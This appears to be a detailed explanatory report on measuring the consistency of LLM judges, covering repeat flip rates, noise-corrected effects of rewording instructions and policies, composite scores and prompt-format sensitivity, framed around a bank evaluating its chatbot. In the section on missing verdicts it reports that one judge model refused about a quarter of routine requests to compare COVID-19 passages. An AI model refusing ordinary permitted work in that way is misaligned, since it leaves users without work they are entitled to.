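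The researchers first suspected that the model had changed overnight. To check, they sent the same 100 requests five times a day on two days, with at least two hours between rounds, and later tried other providers and their own server.

| Conditions | Identical full rankings |
|---|---|
| Same provider, same day | 80.5% |
| Same provider, different days | 80.0% |
| DeepSeek, same day | 87.9% |
| OpenAI, same day | 85.0% |
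| Qwen, same day | 77.5% |
| Mistral, same day | 74.0% |
| Own server, no other traffic | 98.7% |
| Own server, eight other streams of requests | 89.3% |

Waiting a day made almost no difference, and a second round over five more days gave 81.5% within a day and 81.0% between days. However, the daily figure ranged from 78.0% to 82.5%, and the researchers recorded nothing that would have identified the worst day in advance.

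The four providers served different models, so the table is not a ranking of the companies. The "system fingerprint", a field that some providers return to identify their configuration, did not predict stability. OpenAI returned 19 different values in one day, and pairs of replies with the same value agreed slightly less often than pairs with different values. DeepSeek's value never changed, although about 12% of its rankings did.

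The researchers ran an open model on their own server with batch-invariant inference switched on. When the server was otherwise idle, 1.28% of repeated rankings differed, compared with 10.75% when it was also handling eight other streams of requests. They tested only one model on one type of graphics card. The result suggests that load alone can cause as much disagreement as the researchers saw at commercial providers, but they don't claim that load was the cause there. A bank that tests its own server on a quiet evening could badly underestimate the disagreement on a working day.

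In a final experiment, the judge received one correct solution and nine with deliberate mistakes. It ranked the correct one above a wrong one in 79% of comparisons when the error was between 0.1% and 1% of the answer, and in 98.6% when it was between 10% and 100%. But the type of mistake mattered more than its size, and for four of the five types, larger errors were no easier to detect. Even if this judge produced the same ranking every time, it would not order the answers by how wrong they are.

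These figures do not apply to every judge. Zhu and Zhang say that their task created the near-ties, and that judges comparing clearly different answers may be more stable.

### Why some judges look much steadier

In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two small OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, choose the better of two answers to each of 29 tasks, 50 times per task. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts differed from the majority verdict for their task. Yagubyan calls this the flip rate, but it is lower than the rate at which two runs would disagree. If a judge picks one answer 40 times and the other 10 times, the flip rate is 20%, but two runs chosen at random disagree about 33% of the time.

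The rate also varied widely between tasks. The median was 4% for one judge and 6% for the other. Verdicts never changed on about a third of tasks, but for each judge, eight of the 29 tasks had rates above 20%. A single verdict matched the majority of all 50 trials 86.6% of the time. Taking the majority vote of 11 trials raised agreement to 95%, but for the less stable half of the tasks, even 50 trials were not enough to reach that level.

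The design made disagreement likely. Yagubyan chose answers of similar quality, which the judges scored at 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10 on average, and left the temperature at 1. Yagubyan also randomized the order of the answers between trials, so a judge that always preferred the first answer would have appeared to disagree with itself. In a smaller test at temperature zero, the disagreement rates fell to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini.

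Norman and colleagues found much better repeatability when they ran 17 judges three to five times per item at temperature zero. On MT-Bench, which pairs answers to everyday questions, only 0.5% to 5.7% of verdicts went against a judge's own majority. On JudgeBench, which tests harder judgements of correctness, the range was 1.1% to 8.1%. These results are close to Yagubyan's at temperature zero. GPT-4o-mini, which both studies tested, went against its own majority in 2.5% of verdicts on MT-Bench, 2.8% on Yagubyan's tasks and 6.1% on JudgeBench, compared with 13.3% at a temperature of 1. The temperature setting therefore seems to explain most of the apparent conflict between the two studies. But Norman and colleagues switched off or limited the models' built-in reasoning where they could, so judges that reason at length may behave differently.

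How often a judge agrees with itself also depends on the model, even in the same field. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), three judges each scored 15 essay answers from the Thai bar exam three times at temperature zero. Their chance-corrected agreement with themselves was 0.998 for Claude Opus 4.6, 0.945 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 0.877 for GPT-5.4 Pro. These are rough estimates because the sample was so small. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026) reports flip rates from 0.13% to 9.7% among four judges on one cloud platform.

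A team can therefore expect good repeatability if most of its cases are clear, the temperature is zero and the verdict is a single label, and worse repeatability if the judge has to tell nearly equal items apart, rank many items or write long explanations. Published rates can't replace measuring the team's own judge on the team's own records.

### Running the repeat baseline

The team should use stored records, the exact prompt and the software that will run the real evaluation. That software may add its own instructions, retry failed requests or cut off long replies, any of which can affect a verdict. The team should also check that its settings take effect. Zhu and Zhang found that one provider rejected a temperature of zero, and one of their attempts produced 100 unusable replies because a setting in their code never reached the provider.

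Response caching has to be off because it returns stored replies. Ayyagari warns that adding a random string to each prompt, a common way to bypass a cache, also changes the prompt slightly. A provider's own option for disabling the cache is better.

Researchers recommend different numbers of repeats. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) uses three and reports that six give more reliable estimates for individual items. Norman and colleagues recommend at least three, Ayyagari at least five and Yagubyan at least ten. A bank could reasonably start with five passes over 300 randomly chosen records, or 1,500 calls. Adding records improves the estimate of the overall flip rate, while adding repeats helps find the unstable records. A record that the judge fails one time in ten has an 18% chance of getting differing verdicts in two runs, 41% in five and 65% in ten.

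If failures are rare, the team should add a group of failed and borderline records and report its flip rate separately. Three hundred records are too few to confirm a limit as strict as the employer's 0.5%.

Each pass should go through the whole set once, rather than send one record five times in a row. The bank could run passes on Monday morning and afternoon, Wednesday morning and evening, and the following Monday morning, so that it can compare runs on the same day with runs on different days. If verdicts change much more between days than within a day, the provider may have altered something. The schedule should include the hours when the evaluation will normally run, and a bank with its own server should test that server under its usual load.

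Suppose the five passes give these results:

| Verdicts on a record | Records | Pairs of runs that disagree |
|---|---|---|
| All five the same | 270 | 0 of 10 |
| Four against one | 18 | 4 of 10 |
| Three against two | 12 | 6 of 10 |

The flip rate is the average share of disagreeing pairs, (18 × 0.4 + 12 × 0.6) / 300 = 4.8%, so repeat agreement is 95.2%. The team should subtract this 4.8% when it later measures the effect of a rewording. The same results could also be reported as "10% of records changed at least once" or, in Yagubyan's sense, as a rate of 2.8%. A report should therefore say which figure it gives and how many passes it used, because the share of records that ever change grows with every extra pass. If the team runs further repeats on the 30 unstable records, it should leave the extra results out of the flip rate, because including them would give those records too much weight.

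The team should decide how to count refusals and unreadable replies before first running the judge. The simplest rule is to treat each as a separate outcome, so that a change from PASS to a refusal counts as a flip. Dropping them can make a judge look much more consistent than it is. On Zhu and Zhang's idle server, 98.7% of rankings matched among well-formed replies, but only 92.8% did when malformed ones counted as disagreements. The team should report both figures, along with the number of invalid replies, because a judge can also fail consistently. One of DeepSeek's replies had the same wrong format, identical to the byte, in all ten rounds.

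Many unreadable replies come from the set-up and are easy to prevent. In a pilot by Ayyagari, about 24% of one judge's replies had no readable verdict, mostly because they reached the length limit before giving one. Requiring replies to follow a fixed structure with a field for the verdict almost eliminated the problem. If the real evaluation automatically retries invalid replies, the baseline should do the same and record the number of retries. Nobody should keep rerunning a request by hand to get a usable answer.

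A small pilot can show early whether the required repeatability is realistic. Zhu and Zhang estimate that a pilot using about 2% of their calls would have shown that both of their thresholds were out of reach. If the bank's pilot misses its limit, the bank should change how it produces the verdict and keep the limit, which reflects the consequences of a wrong verdict. In a simulation based on their same-day results, Zhu and Zhang found that combining five rankings into one would raise the share of identical results from about 80% to 98%, with five times as many calls.

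## Testing whether rewording the judge's instructions changes the verdict

The bank's five passes with an identical prompt gave a flip rate of 4.8%. If the compliance team rewords the instruction and 9% of verdicts change, roughly half of those changes would have happened anyway. The team can attribute the other half to the wording only if both instructions ask for the same decision, which is harder to establish than the arithmetic.

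### Writing instructions that ask for the same decision

A fair pair of instructions differs in wording, sentence order or layout, but would lead a careful reader to the same verdict on every item. Bellibatlu and colleagues wrote five instructions for each of their four tasks and used all ten pairs per task. Their program checks for mismatched answers and inverted questions, and confirms that each instruction uses its own task's vocabulary. It also rejects near-duplicates, which would otherwise let an organisation pass the test with a change as small as a moved comma.

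In the task where the judge picks one of two responses, some instructions ask for the "better" response, one asks which is "of higher quality" and another asks for the "stronger" one. A judge might reasonably treat these wordings differently when one response is better written and the other is more useful. Nobody independent rated the forty pairs. The researchers had a model check them, and it approved every pair, but they discarded the check as circular because the model had consulted the code behind the pairs instead of judging the wording.

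The assumption that the two instructions are equivalent is the most open to attack, because a company whose judge fails the test will naturally blame the wording. Bellibatlu and colleagues argue that equivalence depends on the pair of instructions and not on the item being judged, so a critic has only forty pairs to examine. That is mostly right, but two instructions can mean the same thing for ordinary items and different things for rare ones. "Accurate" and "factually correct" mean the same for nearly every statement, but a true sentence that leaves a false impression might count as factually correct without being accurate. A chatbot that discusses past returns could produce many such sentences.

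*Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* describes a more demanding method, in which three annotators certified each pair of original and rewritten policies by comparing them on six features. The table applies these features to the bank's rule about investment warnings, with made-up rewrites that would fail.

| Feature | What must stay the same | A rewrite that changes it |
|---|---|---|
| Force | Whether the rule requires or only recommends | "Must warn" becomes "should warn" |
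| Scope | Which cases the rule covers | "Answers that mention returns" becomes "answers that forecast returns" |
| Exceptions | Which cases the rule exempts | An exemption for questions about fees disappears |
| Burden of proof | Who has to justify the conduct | The customer, not the bank, must show that a warning was needed |
| Default | The verdict when the evidence is unclear | "If in doubt, fail" becomes "if in doubt, pass" |
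| Threshold | How serious a lapse must be | "Any omission" becomes "a serious omission" |

A pair passed only if all three annotators found all six features unchanged. About 97% of the rewrites meant to preserve the meaning passed at the first attempt, and the researchers regenerated the rest until they passed. But the annotators also found no change in 30% of the rewrites meant to shift the meaning. Those rewrites may not have changed anything, or the annotators may have been too ready to judge two texts equivalent.

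The study's own examples give some support to the second explanation. One rule is that an AI agent "must not share private information without verified authorization". The supposedly equivalent version prohibits "disclosing confidential data without confirmed consent". A data protection lawyer would object, since an employer can authorise a disclosure to which the employee never consented, and a trade secret is confidential without being private. In a regulated field, at least one certifier should know which words have a legal meaning.

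A bank could also check whether two wordings are equivalent by giving one to half of its compliance officers and the other to the rest, with the same thirty borderline answers to assess. If the two groups reach clearly different verdicts, the wordings are not equivalent in practice, and the bank should not treat a difference in the judge's verdicts between them as a fault in the judge.

### Subtracting the judge's own noise

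Bellibatlu and colleagues send each item to the judge four times, twice with wording A and twice with wording B. They measure how often the verdicts agree across the two wordings, then subtract how often they agree when the same wording is repeated. The result is the excess flip rate with its sign reversed, so a value of −0.04 means that rewording changes four more verdicts per hundred than repetition does.

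To see what this difference measures, take a single item and let pₖ be the probability that the judge returns label k under wording A, and qₖ the probability under wording B. Two independent runs agree when both return the same label, so:

agreement across wordings = Σ pₖqₖ

repeat agreement = ½ (Σ pₖ² + Σ qₖ²)

Subtracting the second from the first gives:

difference = −½ Σ (pₖ² − 2pₖqₖ + qₖ²) = −½ Σ (pₖ − qₖ)²

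The expected value is therefore minus half the summed squared differences between the two verdict distributions. It is zero if the wordings give identical probabilities and negative otherwise. Suppose a judge passes a chatbot answer with probability 0.9 under wording A and 0.7 under wording B:

- Across wordings, the verdicts agree with probability 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.66.
- Two runs of wording A agree with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, and two runs of wording B with probability 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58. The average is 0.70.
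- The difference is 0.66 − 0.70 = −0.04.

Both wordings need a repeat run. Repeating only wording A would have given the team 0.66 − 0.82 = −0.16. Repeating only wording B would have given 0.66 − 0.58 = +0.08, which would wrongly suggest that rewording made the judge more consistent. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (Yorke, 2026) also compares the result of changing an instruction with the average from rerunning each version unchanged.

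With only two labels, the excess flip rate on an item equals the square of the change in its pass probability, so a drop from 0.9 to 0.7 gives an excess flip rate of 0.2² = 0.04. If every record changed this way, the bank's failure rate would rise from 10% to 30%, but its excess flip rate would be only four percentage points. A small excess flip rate can therefore accompany a large change in the failure rate, so the bank should report both.

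For example, the bank's judge might have a flip rate of 4.8% on repeats of the original instruction, 6.0% on repeats of the new one and 9.3% between the two. The excess flip rate is 9.3 − (4.8 + 6.0) / 2 = 3.9 percentage points. If 7.2% of records changed from pass to fail and 2.1% from fail to pass, the failure rate also rose by 5.1 points, more than the one point the bank had decided to allow.

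### Why a noisy judge can look insensitive to wording

If a judge often disagrees with itself under the same wording, rewording the instructions can lower its agreement only slightly. Suppose it passes a borderline answer 60% of the time under wording A and 40% under wording B. Two runs then agree 52% of the time under the same wording and 48% across wordings, a difference of −0.04, which looks harmless. At temperature zero, the same judge would always pick its more likely label, passing the answer under A and failing it under B. The difference would then be −1, even though the judge's underlying leanings had not changed.

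In *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges*, Feng, Meng and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3.6-27B choose between two answers for each of 40 items, using 48 wordings of the prompt and both orders of the answers. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 cut the average chance that two identical requests disagreed from about 35% to 0.6%. But their measure of the wording effect, which uses squared differences between verdict distributions, rose from 0.011 to 0.054, nearly a fivefold increase (interval 3.3 to 8.5 times).

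Looking only at raw agreement would have led to the opposite conclusion. Agreement between verdicts under different wordings rose from 57% to 71% as the temperature fell, because the judge became much more repeatable. Omitting the correction for noise can also change which judge seems better. In another comparison, Feng and colleagues first found Qwen more sensitive to wording than Gemma 3, a model from Google, but after the correction Gemma 3 was more sensitive. They did not have people check that their prompts kept the same meaning, so some of the measured effect may come from real differences between the questions.

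In a pilot for *JudgeSense*, an incorrect setting lowered repeat agreement to 0.864 and hid the whole effect of wording, and nothing in the output revealed the error. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore draw no conclusion about a judge on any task where its repeat agreement is below 0.90. This rule tends to exclude cases with small measured effects. When they included every case, the loss on their least stable task fell from 0.181 to 0.158, though none of their overall conclusions changed.

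### How much agreement rewording costs

The main experiment covered 880 items and 25 judges. The items came from existing collections with human labels and included true and false statements, summaries of news articles and passages from research on COVID-19. All but one judge ran at temperature zero. The table gives the average loss of agreement after subtracting noise.

| Task | Items | Possible verdicts | Loss from rewording | Clearly above 0.02 after grouping judges by vendor |
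|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rate a summary's coherence | 250 | 1 to 5 | 0.181 | Yes |
| Decide whether a statement is correct | 250 | Yes or no | 0.057 | Yes |
| Pick the better of two responses | 130 | A or B | 0.045 | No |
| Pick the more relevant of two passages | 250 | A or B | 0.034 | No |

Bellibatlu and colleagues test whether the loss exceeds 0.02, the smallest loss they consider important in practice. Showing only that the loss is not zero would prove little, because the expected difference can never be positive. They chose 0.02 after seeing the first judge's results, which weakens the test, but the coherence loss is so large that a stricter threshold would not change that result.

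The last column of the table depends on whether the judges count as independent. Seven of the 25 came from Alibaba, and models from one company share training data and methods, so seven similar results from Alibaba are weaker evidence than seven from unrelated companies. If every judge counted as independent, all four losses would exceed the threshold. Grouping the judges by vendor makes the standard errors about 1.4 to 1.6 times as large, and then only the losses in coherence and factuality are clearly above the threshold, with preference falling just short. An important loss in preference or relevance is unproven but still possible.

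The effect is largest for coherence, where it is hardest to explain by differences in what the instructions asked for. All five coherence instructions define 1 as incoherent and 5 as very coherent, and all ask for a number alone. They are closer in meaning than "better" and "stronger" are, yet switching between them reduced agreement four times as much as switching between those two words.

Much of the coherence loss comes from the five-point scale, which leaves more room for a judge's ratings to differ between wordings. When the researchers merged scores of 4 and 5 into "high" and the rest into "low", the loss fell from 0.181 to 0.074, still about 1.3 times the loss on factuality. Most of the changed ratings had moved by only one point. The merged scale may also hide real changes, since a rating that drops from 5 to 4 still counts as "high". "Making verdicts less dependent on wording" covers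 whether to use a narrower scale.

The numbers on a rating scale can influence a judge. *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (2026) reversed the numbering of rating scales but kept the definition of each level, then converted the ratings back. Across 35 combinations of judge and benchmark, reversing the numbers never improved agreement and often reduced it by more than the judge's own noise would explain. A bank that changes "1 = best" to "5 = best" should therefore test the new version as it would any other rewording.

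Judges also differed greatly. Among those with adequate repeat agreement, the loss on coherence ranged from 0.062 for Gemini 3.7 Flash to 0.332 for the small Llama 3.1 8B. Within the Qwen3 family, however, results did not consistently improve with size across models with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters. Most of the judges were small or medium-sized and none came from OpenAI, so the averages may not apply to a particular organisation's judge. A test of a single judge also needs many items. In 36 of the 87 usable combinations of judge and task, the sample was too small to reliably detect an effect of the size observed.

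Missing verdicts can distort this test, as one medical result shows. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused about a quarter of the requests to compare COVID-19 passages, while Claude Haiku 4.5 refused none of them. Sonnet also gave unreadable replies to 33% of the requests it attempted under one set of wordings and 12% under the other. Some instructions did not clearly limit the reply to a single label, so part of the apparent wording effect was a difference in output format. Both instructions in a pair should impose the same format, and the team should count the items that the judge answers under one wording but refuses under the other.

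### The same judge inside an agent

Bellibatlu and colleagues also ran Haiku through an agent harness, software that lets a model carry out longer tasks. The harness sent the items in batches of fifty and did not let them set the temperature. On coherence, agreement across wordings fell from 0.792 to 0.560, so the judge changed its verdict about twice as often. But its repeat agreement fell even further, from 0.998 to 0.684. The measured loss from rewording, which is the difference between the two, therefore shrank from 0.206 to 0.124, although the judge had become much less reliable.

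The loss shrank by between 40% and 86% across the four tasks. The comparison involved only one model and one harness, but it shows that a result from querying a model directly may not apply to the same model inside an agent. The bank should always publish the repeat agreement beside the excess flip rate.

### What went wrong in the first version

The researchers withdrew an earlier version of *JudgeSense* after review. It always put the correct candidate first, and it included an instruction that reversed the meaning of the answers. One prompt asked whether a statement was correct, while another asked whether it contained errors and told the judge to answer NO if the statement was accurate. A judge that answered YES to the first and NO to the second was right both times, but the benchmark counted this as a changed verdict.

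Every judge appeared to change its verdict at nearly the same rate on these pairs. This suggests a fault in the test, because real judges differ in how often they change their verdicts. An organisation can run the same check by testing several unrelated judges on each pair of instructions and inspecting any pair where they all do so at similar rates.

In the first version, the researchers also concluded that the task mattered more than the choice of judge. They had tested only three judges, all from Anthropic, which behaved alike because they were closely related. When they tested 25 judges, differences between judges were about as large as differences between tasks, so they withdrew the claim.

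Rebuilding the benchmark introduced new faults. The program that assigned wordings to items cycled through them in step with the alternation of true and false statements, so the wording alone revealed the correct answer. The researchers found this by testing how well a rule that did not use the content could score. A bank can do the same before running its judge, for example by checking whether one version of its instruction accompanies most of the failing records.

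### Ignoring a reworded rule and responding to a changed one

A judge that ignored its instructions would pass every test described so far, since rewording them could not affect its verdict. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, therefore require a valid judge to keep its verdict after an edit that preserves what is being judged, and to change it after a small edit that alters what is being judged.

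*Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* applied this two-sided test to policies. The judges read records of AI agents' actions and decided whether each agent had acted safely under a six-rule policy. The researchers reworded the policy by changing the sentence structure, replacing words with synonyms or moving exceptions to the front, and annotators certified these rewrites as equivalent. The researchers then replaced the policy with a strict version and a lenient version that covered the same risks. They subtracted the rate at which verdicts flipped on identical requests from the flip rate for the equivalent rewrites.

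| Judge | Flip rate on identical requests | Excess flips, exceptions moved | Excess flips, all equivalent rewrites | Flips from strict to lenient policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.8% | 2.7% | 1.1% | 61.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.7% | 6.4% | 3.6% | 32.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5.0% | 9.1% | 3.5% | 70.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.1% | 6.6% | 7.6% | 35.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.3% | −0.8% | −0.8% | 59.0% |

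Moving the exceptions had the largest effect on Haiku and DeepSeek. The 9.1% for DeepSeek is uncertain, with an interval from 3.2% to 14.6%, but the same kind of rewrite also affected it most on another benchmark and under a second policy. In one case, an agent had republished a public health article. DeepSeek labelled this safe in all three runs with the original policy. With the authorisation exception moved to the front, it labelled the action unsafe and cited a rule about private information, although the article was public.

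This matters for regulated organisations because their policies contain many exceptions. *Same Rule, Different Verdicts* (2026), which studied judges of Korean customer support conversations, notes that criteria with negations, conditions and exceptions involve two known weaknesses of language models, poor handling of negation and sensitivity to format. When the safety study added administrative text (version numbers and review notes) to the policy, between 2.5% and 10.5% of the four smaller judges' verdicts changed, mostly from safe to unsafe. These figures include repeat noise.

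When the policy changed from strict to lenient, 515 of the 516 changed verdicts across the five judges went from unsafe to safe, as expected, so the judges were clearly responding to the policy's content. The researchers nevertheless conclude that judges respond to real changes and meaningless rewrites "with comparable strength". Their figures do not support that for the lenient policy, which changed 32% to 71% of the smaller judges' verdicts, while no equivalent rewrite produced an excess above about 10%.

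Smaller changes in meaning give their conclusion more support. Weakening "must not" to "should avoid" produced excess flips of 4.9% for Haiku, fewer than the 6.4% from moving exceptions. For DeepSeek, the weaker wording produced no excess flips, compared with 9.1% from moving exceptions. These judges followed an obvious instruction to be lenient, but they could not reliably distinguish a subtle change in the rule from a change in its layout.

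The four smaller judges may also have overreacted to the lenient policy. The study calls a case clear if human annotators gave it the same label under strict and lenient standards. On these cases, the lenient policy still changed between 30% and 68% of the smaller judges' verdicts. Some of these changes may be justified, because the annotators' standards were not identical to the policies given to the judges, but others may be unwarranted even if they went in the expected direction.

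GPT-5.6 Sol, a much larger model that OpenAI has since superseded, showed no excess flips from equivalent rewrites. This is encouraging, but the method could understate the effect in two ways. The researchers ran only the original policy more than once, so a rewrite that made the judge steadier would lower the measured excess. They also appear to have compared each rewritten-policy verdict with the majority of three original runs, which is steadier than a single run. If a judge passes an item 90% of the time under both versions, this method gives an expected excess of about −6 percentage points, although the true effect is zero. The distortion is largest for judges whose verdicts vary a lot between identical runs, and those of GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.4-mini varied the most.

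### A composite score and its weights

The researchers combine their results into a Policy Invariance Score, which runs from 0 to 1:

score = 1 − 5 × (0.4 × excess flip rate + 0.3 × share of strict-to-lenient flips in the wrong direction + 0.3 × share of flips on clear cases)

A negative excess counts as zero, and so does a negative score. The third term is the share of all flips that occurred on clear cases under equivalent rewrites. It ranged from 18% to 43% for the four smaller judges, or from 15% to 34% without the rewrites that moved exceptions. GPT-5.4-mini scored 0.70, Haiku 0.47 and DeepSeek 0.28. Gemini scored between 0.03 and 0.41, depending on how its many unreadable replies are counted.

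Excess flips have the largest weight but hardly affect the score, because they are small percentages while the clear-case share is a large one. Haiku loses about 0.07 for its excess flips and 0.47 for its clear-case share. GPT-5.6 Sol had no excess flips and responded perfectly to the lenient policy, but it scores only 0.54 and is labeled "Fragile". Its entire deduction comes from the 31% of its flips that fell on clear cases.

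That deduction is hard to justify. The first term subtracts repeat noise but the third does not, so GPT-5.6 Sol loses points for flips that identical requests would also have produced. The share also depends on the mix of cases. GPT-5.6 Sol was tested in the same configuration as Haiku and DeepSeek, which judged 100 clear and 50 ambiguous cases. Three of the five rewrites used for this calculation were certified as equivalent. If flips fell at random, about 40% of them (two-thirds × three-fifths) would count against the judge, more than the 31% observed. GPT-5.4-mini, which got the best score, had equal numbers of clear and ambiguous cases, so its expected share was 30%.

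A share also doesn't reflect how many verdicts changed. Suppose two judges respond perfectly to the lenient policy and show no excess flips. The first changes 2 verdicts in 1,000, both on clear cases, and scores 0. The second changes 200, of which 36 are on clear cases, and scores 0.73. Most organisations would prefer the first. A better third term would be the excess flip rate on clear cases alone. The three models are nearly equal on that measure, which the researchers also report: 2.7% for GPT-5.4-mini, 3.3% for Haiku and 3.7% for DeepSeek.

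The researchers tried 2,000 random sets of weights, and GPT-5.4-mini almost always came first among the four smaller judges. But changing the weights does not correct the third term, and the scores are not very stable. When the researchers repeated the test with the same policy and number of reruns, DeepSeek's score rose from 0.28 to 0.48. Under a second policy, DeepSeek scored 0.66, and GPT-5.4-mini went from the fewest excess flips to the most.

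Chen and colleagues give a more general reason to avoid a single score. They prove that a judge's ability to ignore irrelevant edits is independent of its ability to notice relevant ones, and that no single score can preserve every comparison between judges on both. A bank choosing a judge should look at a separate figure for each ability, measured with the bank's own policy.

### Judges that keep their verdict when the rule is reversed

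A judge can also fail in the opposite way, by keeping its verdict when its rule changes. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) tested this with HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with criteria written by clinicians. They took 1,000 conversations with replies from two models, Gemma and Llama, and used a third model to reverse one criterion for each reply. A judge then assessed each reply against both the original and the reversed criterion. It reversed its verdict as expected for only 16.8% of Gemma's replies and 32.2% of Llama's.

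Nearly all the unchanged verdicts were negative. The judge marked 82.4% of Gemma's replies and 64.7% of Llama's as violating both the original criterion and its reversed version. Both verdicts can be correct. If the original criterion is "advises the patient to see a doctor" and the reversed one is "advises the patient not to see a doctor", a reply that never mentions doctors violates both. A true opposite would be "does not advise the patient to see a doctor". Reversed criteria therefore need certification as much as reworded ones do. Bagaria and colleagues inspected the reversed criteria by hand, but they do not report how many were true opposites in this sense.

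The judge was also weak. Qwen2.5-7B is a small model from 2024, and it ran at a temperature of 1 without a repeat baseline, so some of the expected reversals could have happened by chance. In a second experiment, the researchers kept the criterion and replaced a reply that met it with one that broke it. The judge got both verdicts right in 37.7% of pairs and both wrong in 17.8%. A judge that cannot tell whether a reply meets a criterion would fail the reversal test even if it took every criterion into account.

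More recent judges make related mistakes, though probably less often. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) gives examples from several models, but these do not show how common such errors are. In one, the rubric required output in Chinese, but DeepSeek V4 Pro passed an English text because the user had written in English. Matching the user's language is usually sensible, but overriding a written requirement to do so would be a serious error in compliance work, where a rule may deliberately depart from what seems reasonable.

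A bank can test whether the judge responds correctly when a rule's meaning changes. It might change "the answer must warn that the customer could lose money" to "the answer must give this warning before it mentions any return". Before running the judge, compliance officers would mark which of 60 stored answers should get a different verdict under the new rule. If they mark 20 and the judge changes its verdict on 18 of those, it missed two. If it also changes its verdict on 5 of the other 40, the bank should compare that number with how many verdicts change when the judge is rerun with the same instructions before concluding that it applied the new rule incorrectly.

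## Rewording the test questions and restyling the answers

The bank has so far kept its chatbot's answers fixed and changed only the judge's instructions. But customers phrase the same question in many ways, and a chatbot can give the same warning in many styles. If the failure rate holds only for 100 questions exactly as the compliance team typed them, the board can learn little from it about the answers customers receive.

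### Early findings on prompt wording

Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, changed only the formatting of prompts, such as capital letters, spacing and the punctuation after a label. They tried ten formats on each of 53 tasks. The median accuracy gap between a model's best and worst formats was 7.5 percentage points, and for LLaMA-2-13B the gap reached 76 points on one task.

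In *State of What Art?*, Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024) reworded the instructions for 39 tasks and tested 20 models on them. Replacing "excludes" with "lacks" lowered one model's performance by 28% on average and raised that of a larger model from the same family by 46%. On one task, a model ranked first under one wording and ninth under another.

Both teams scored the answers by fixed rules. On most tasks, Mizrahi and colleagues counted a reply as correct only if it matched the expected text exactly. Sclar and colleagues mainly treated the permitted answer with the highest probability as the model's choice. Either method can mark a model wrong when it would have given the right answer in a different form.

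### Flaw or artifact

In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue that this kind of scoring produced much of the reported sensitivity. They gave seven models the questions from six benchmarks, using 12 prompt templates for each. Some templates labelled the options with letters and others with numbers, and some asked for a set sentence such as "The answer is [choice]." They then scored the answers twice where they could, once with the conventional rules and once with an LLM judge that checked whether each reply matched the correct answer.

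On ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, the accuracy of Google's Gemma-2 ranged from 25% to 90% across the templates under the conventional scoring. The standard deviation was 0.28, and it fell to 0.005 with the LLM judge. (The paper also gives a range of 0.17 with the judge, but 12 values that far apart would have a standard deviation of at least 0.035. The intended figure may be 0.017.)

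The ranking of the models also became more stable. In the table, a rank correlation of 1 means the models ranked in the same order under every template. For the last column, people checked one model's answers to 50 questions per benchmark.

| Benchmark | Rank correlation, conventional scoring | Rank correlation, LLM judge | Questions with the same result under all 12 templates, according to people |
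|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 | 86% |
| OpenbookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 | 80% |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 | 52% |
| NarrativeQA | 0.59 | 0.87 | 66% |
| MATH | 0.96 | 0.96 | 68% |

The first three rows compare the same four open models under both methods. Hua and colleagues also report judge-based correlations of 0.90 to 0.95 for these benchmarks, but those figures include three commercial models. The commercial models were well ahead of the others on at least ARC-Challenge, which makes the overall order easier to reproduce. The ranking of the original four models on GPQA Diamond was still unstable.

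The exception is MATH, whose conventional scoring uses algebra software to recognise equivalent expressions and was already as stable as the LLM judge. The improvement elsewhere therefore came from recognising correct answers in different forms, which doesn't always require a language model.

The human check complicates the claim that prompt sensitivity is mostly an artifact. Across all six benchmarks, 27% of questions were answered correctly under some templates and incorrectly under others. People judged the answers, so rigid matching can't explain those changes. The researchers did not report how much answers vary when the same prompt is repeated, so some of the changes may be ordinary variation between runs. Still, the evidence supports a narrower conclusion than the paper's title suggests. Better scoring removes most of the variation in average accuracy, but many individual answers still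 change.

Bellibatlu and colleagues reply that replacing rigid rules with a judge adds the judge's instability to the measurement. Hua and colleagues partly checked this. A second judge gave nearly the same accuracies on ARC-Challenge, and the main judge agreed closely with people on most benchmarks. But their judge was given the correct answer and only had to check whether the response matched it. The bank's judge has to decide whether a vague sentence counts as a warning, so the bank can't assume its verdicts would be as stable.

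### Tests on newer models

Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, shows how much the scoring rule can change the measured effect of prompt wording. Three models answered questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, under four wordings of the prompt. Average accuracy stayed between 83.9% and 85.3%, and wording accounted for only 2.7% of the variance in the estimated score. A fifth wording left out the instruction to answer with a letter, which caused many replies to run on until the software cut them off. If Messing had included that wording and counted the cut-off replies as wrong, wording would have accounted for 70% of the variance.

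Rewording still changes many individual results when answers are free-form. *Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on paraphrased questions from two factual and two mathematical benchmarks. Average accuracy usually changed by no more than five points, but for some models the paraphrases changed the result on up to 23% of questions.

On factual questions, the researchers counted declining to answer separately from answering wrongly, so some of those changes did not involve a correct answer. GPT-3.5's result changed on 21.8% of questions in SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. It was right on 9.1% under the original wording and 6.8% by majority vote across the wordings, so at most 15.9% of questions can have changed to or from a correct answer. On the remaining 5.9% or more, the model switched between answering wrongly and declining.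 That difference would still matter to a bank, because a chatbot that declines to predict a return is safer than one that invents a figure.

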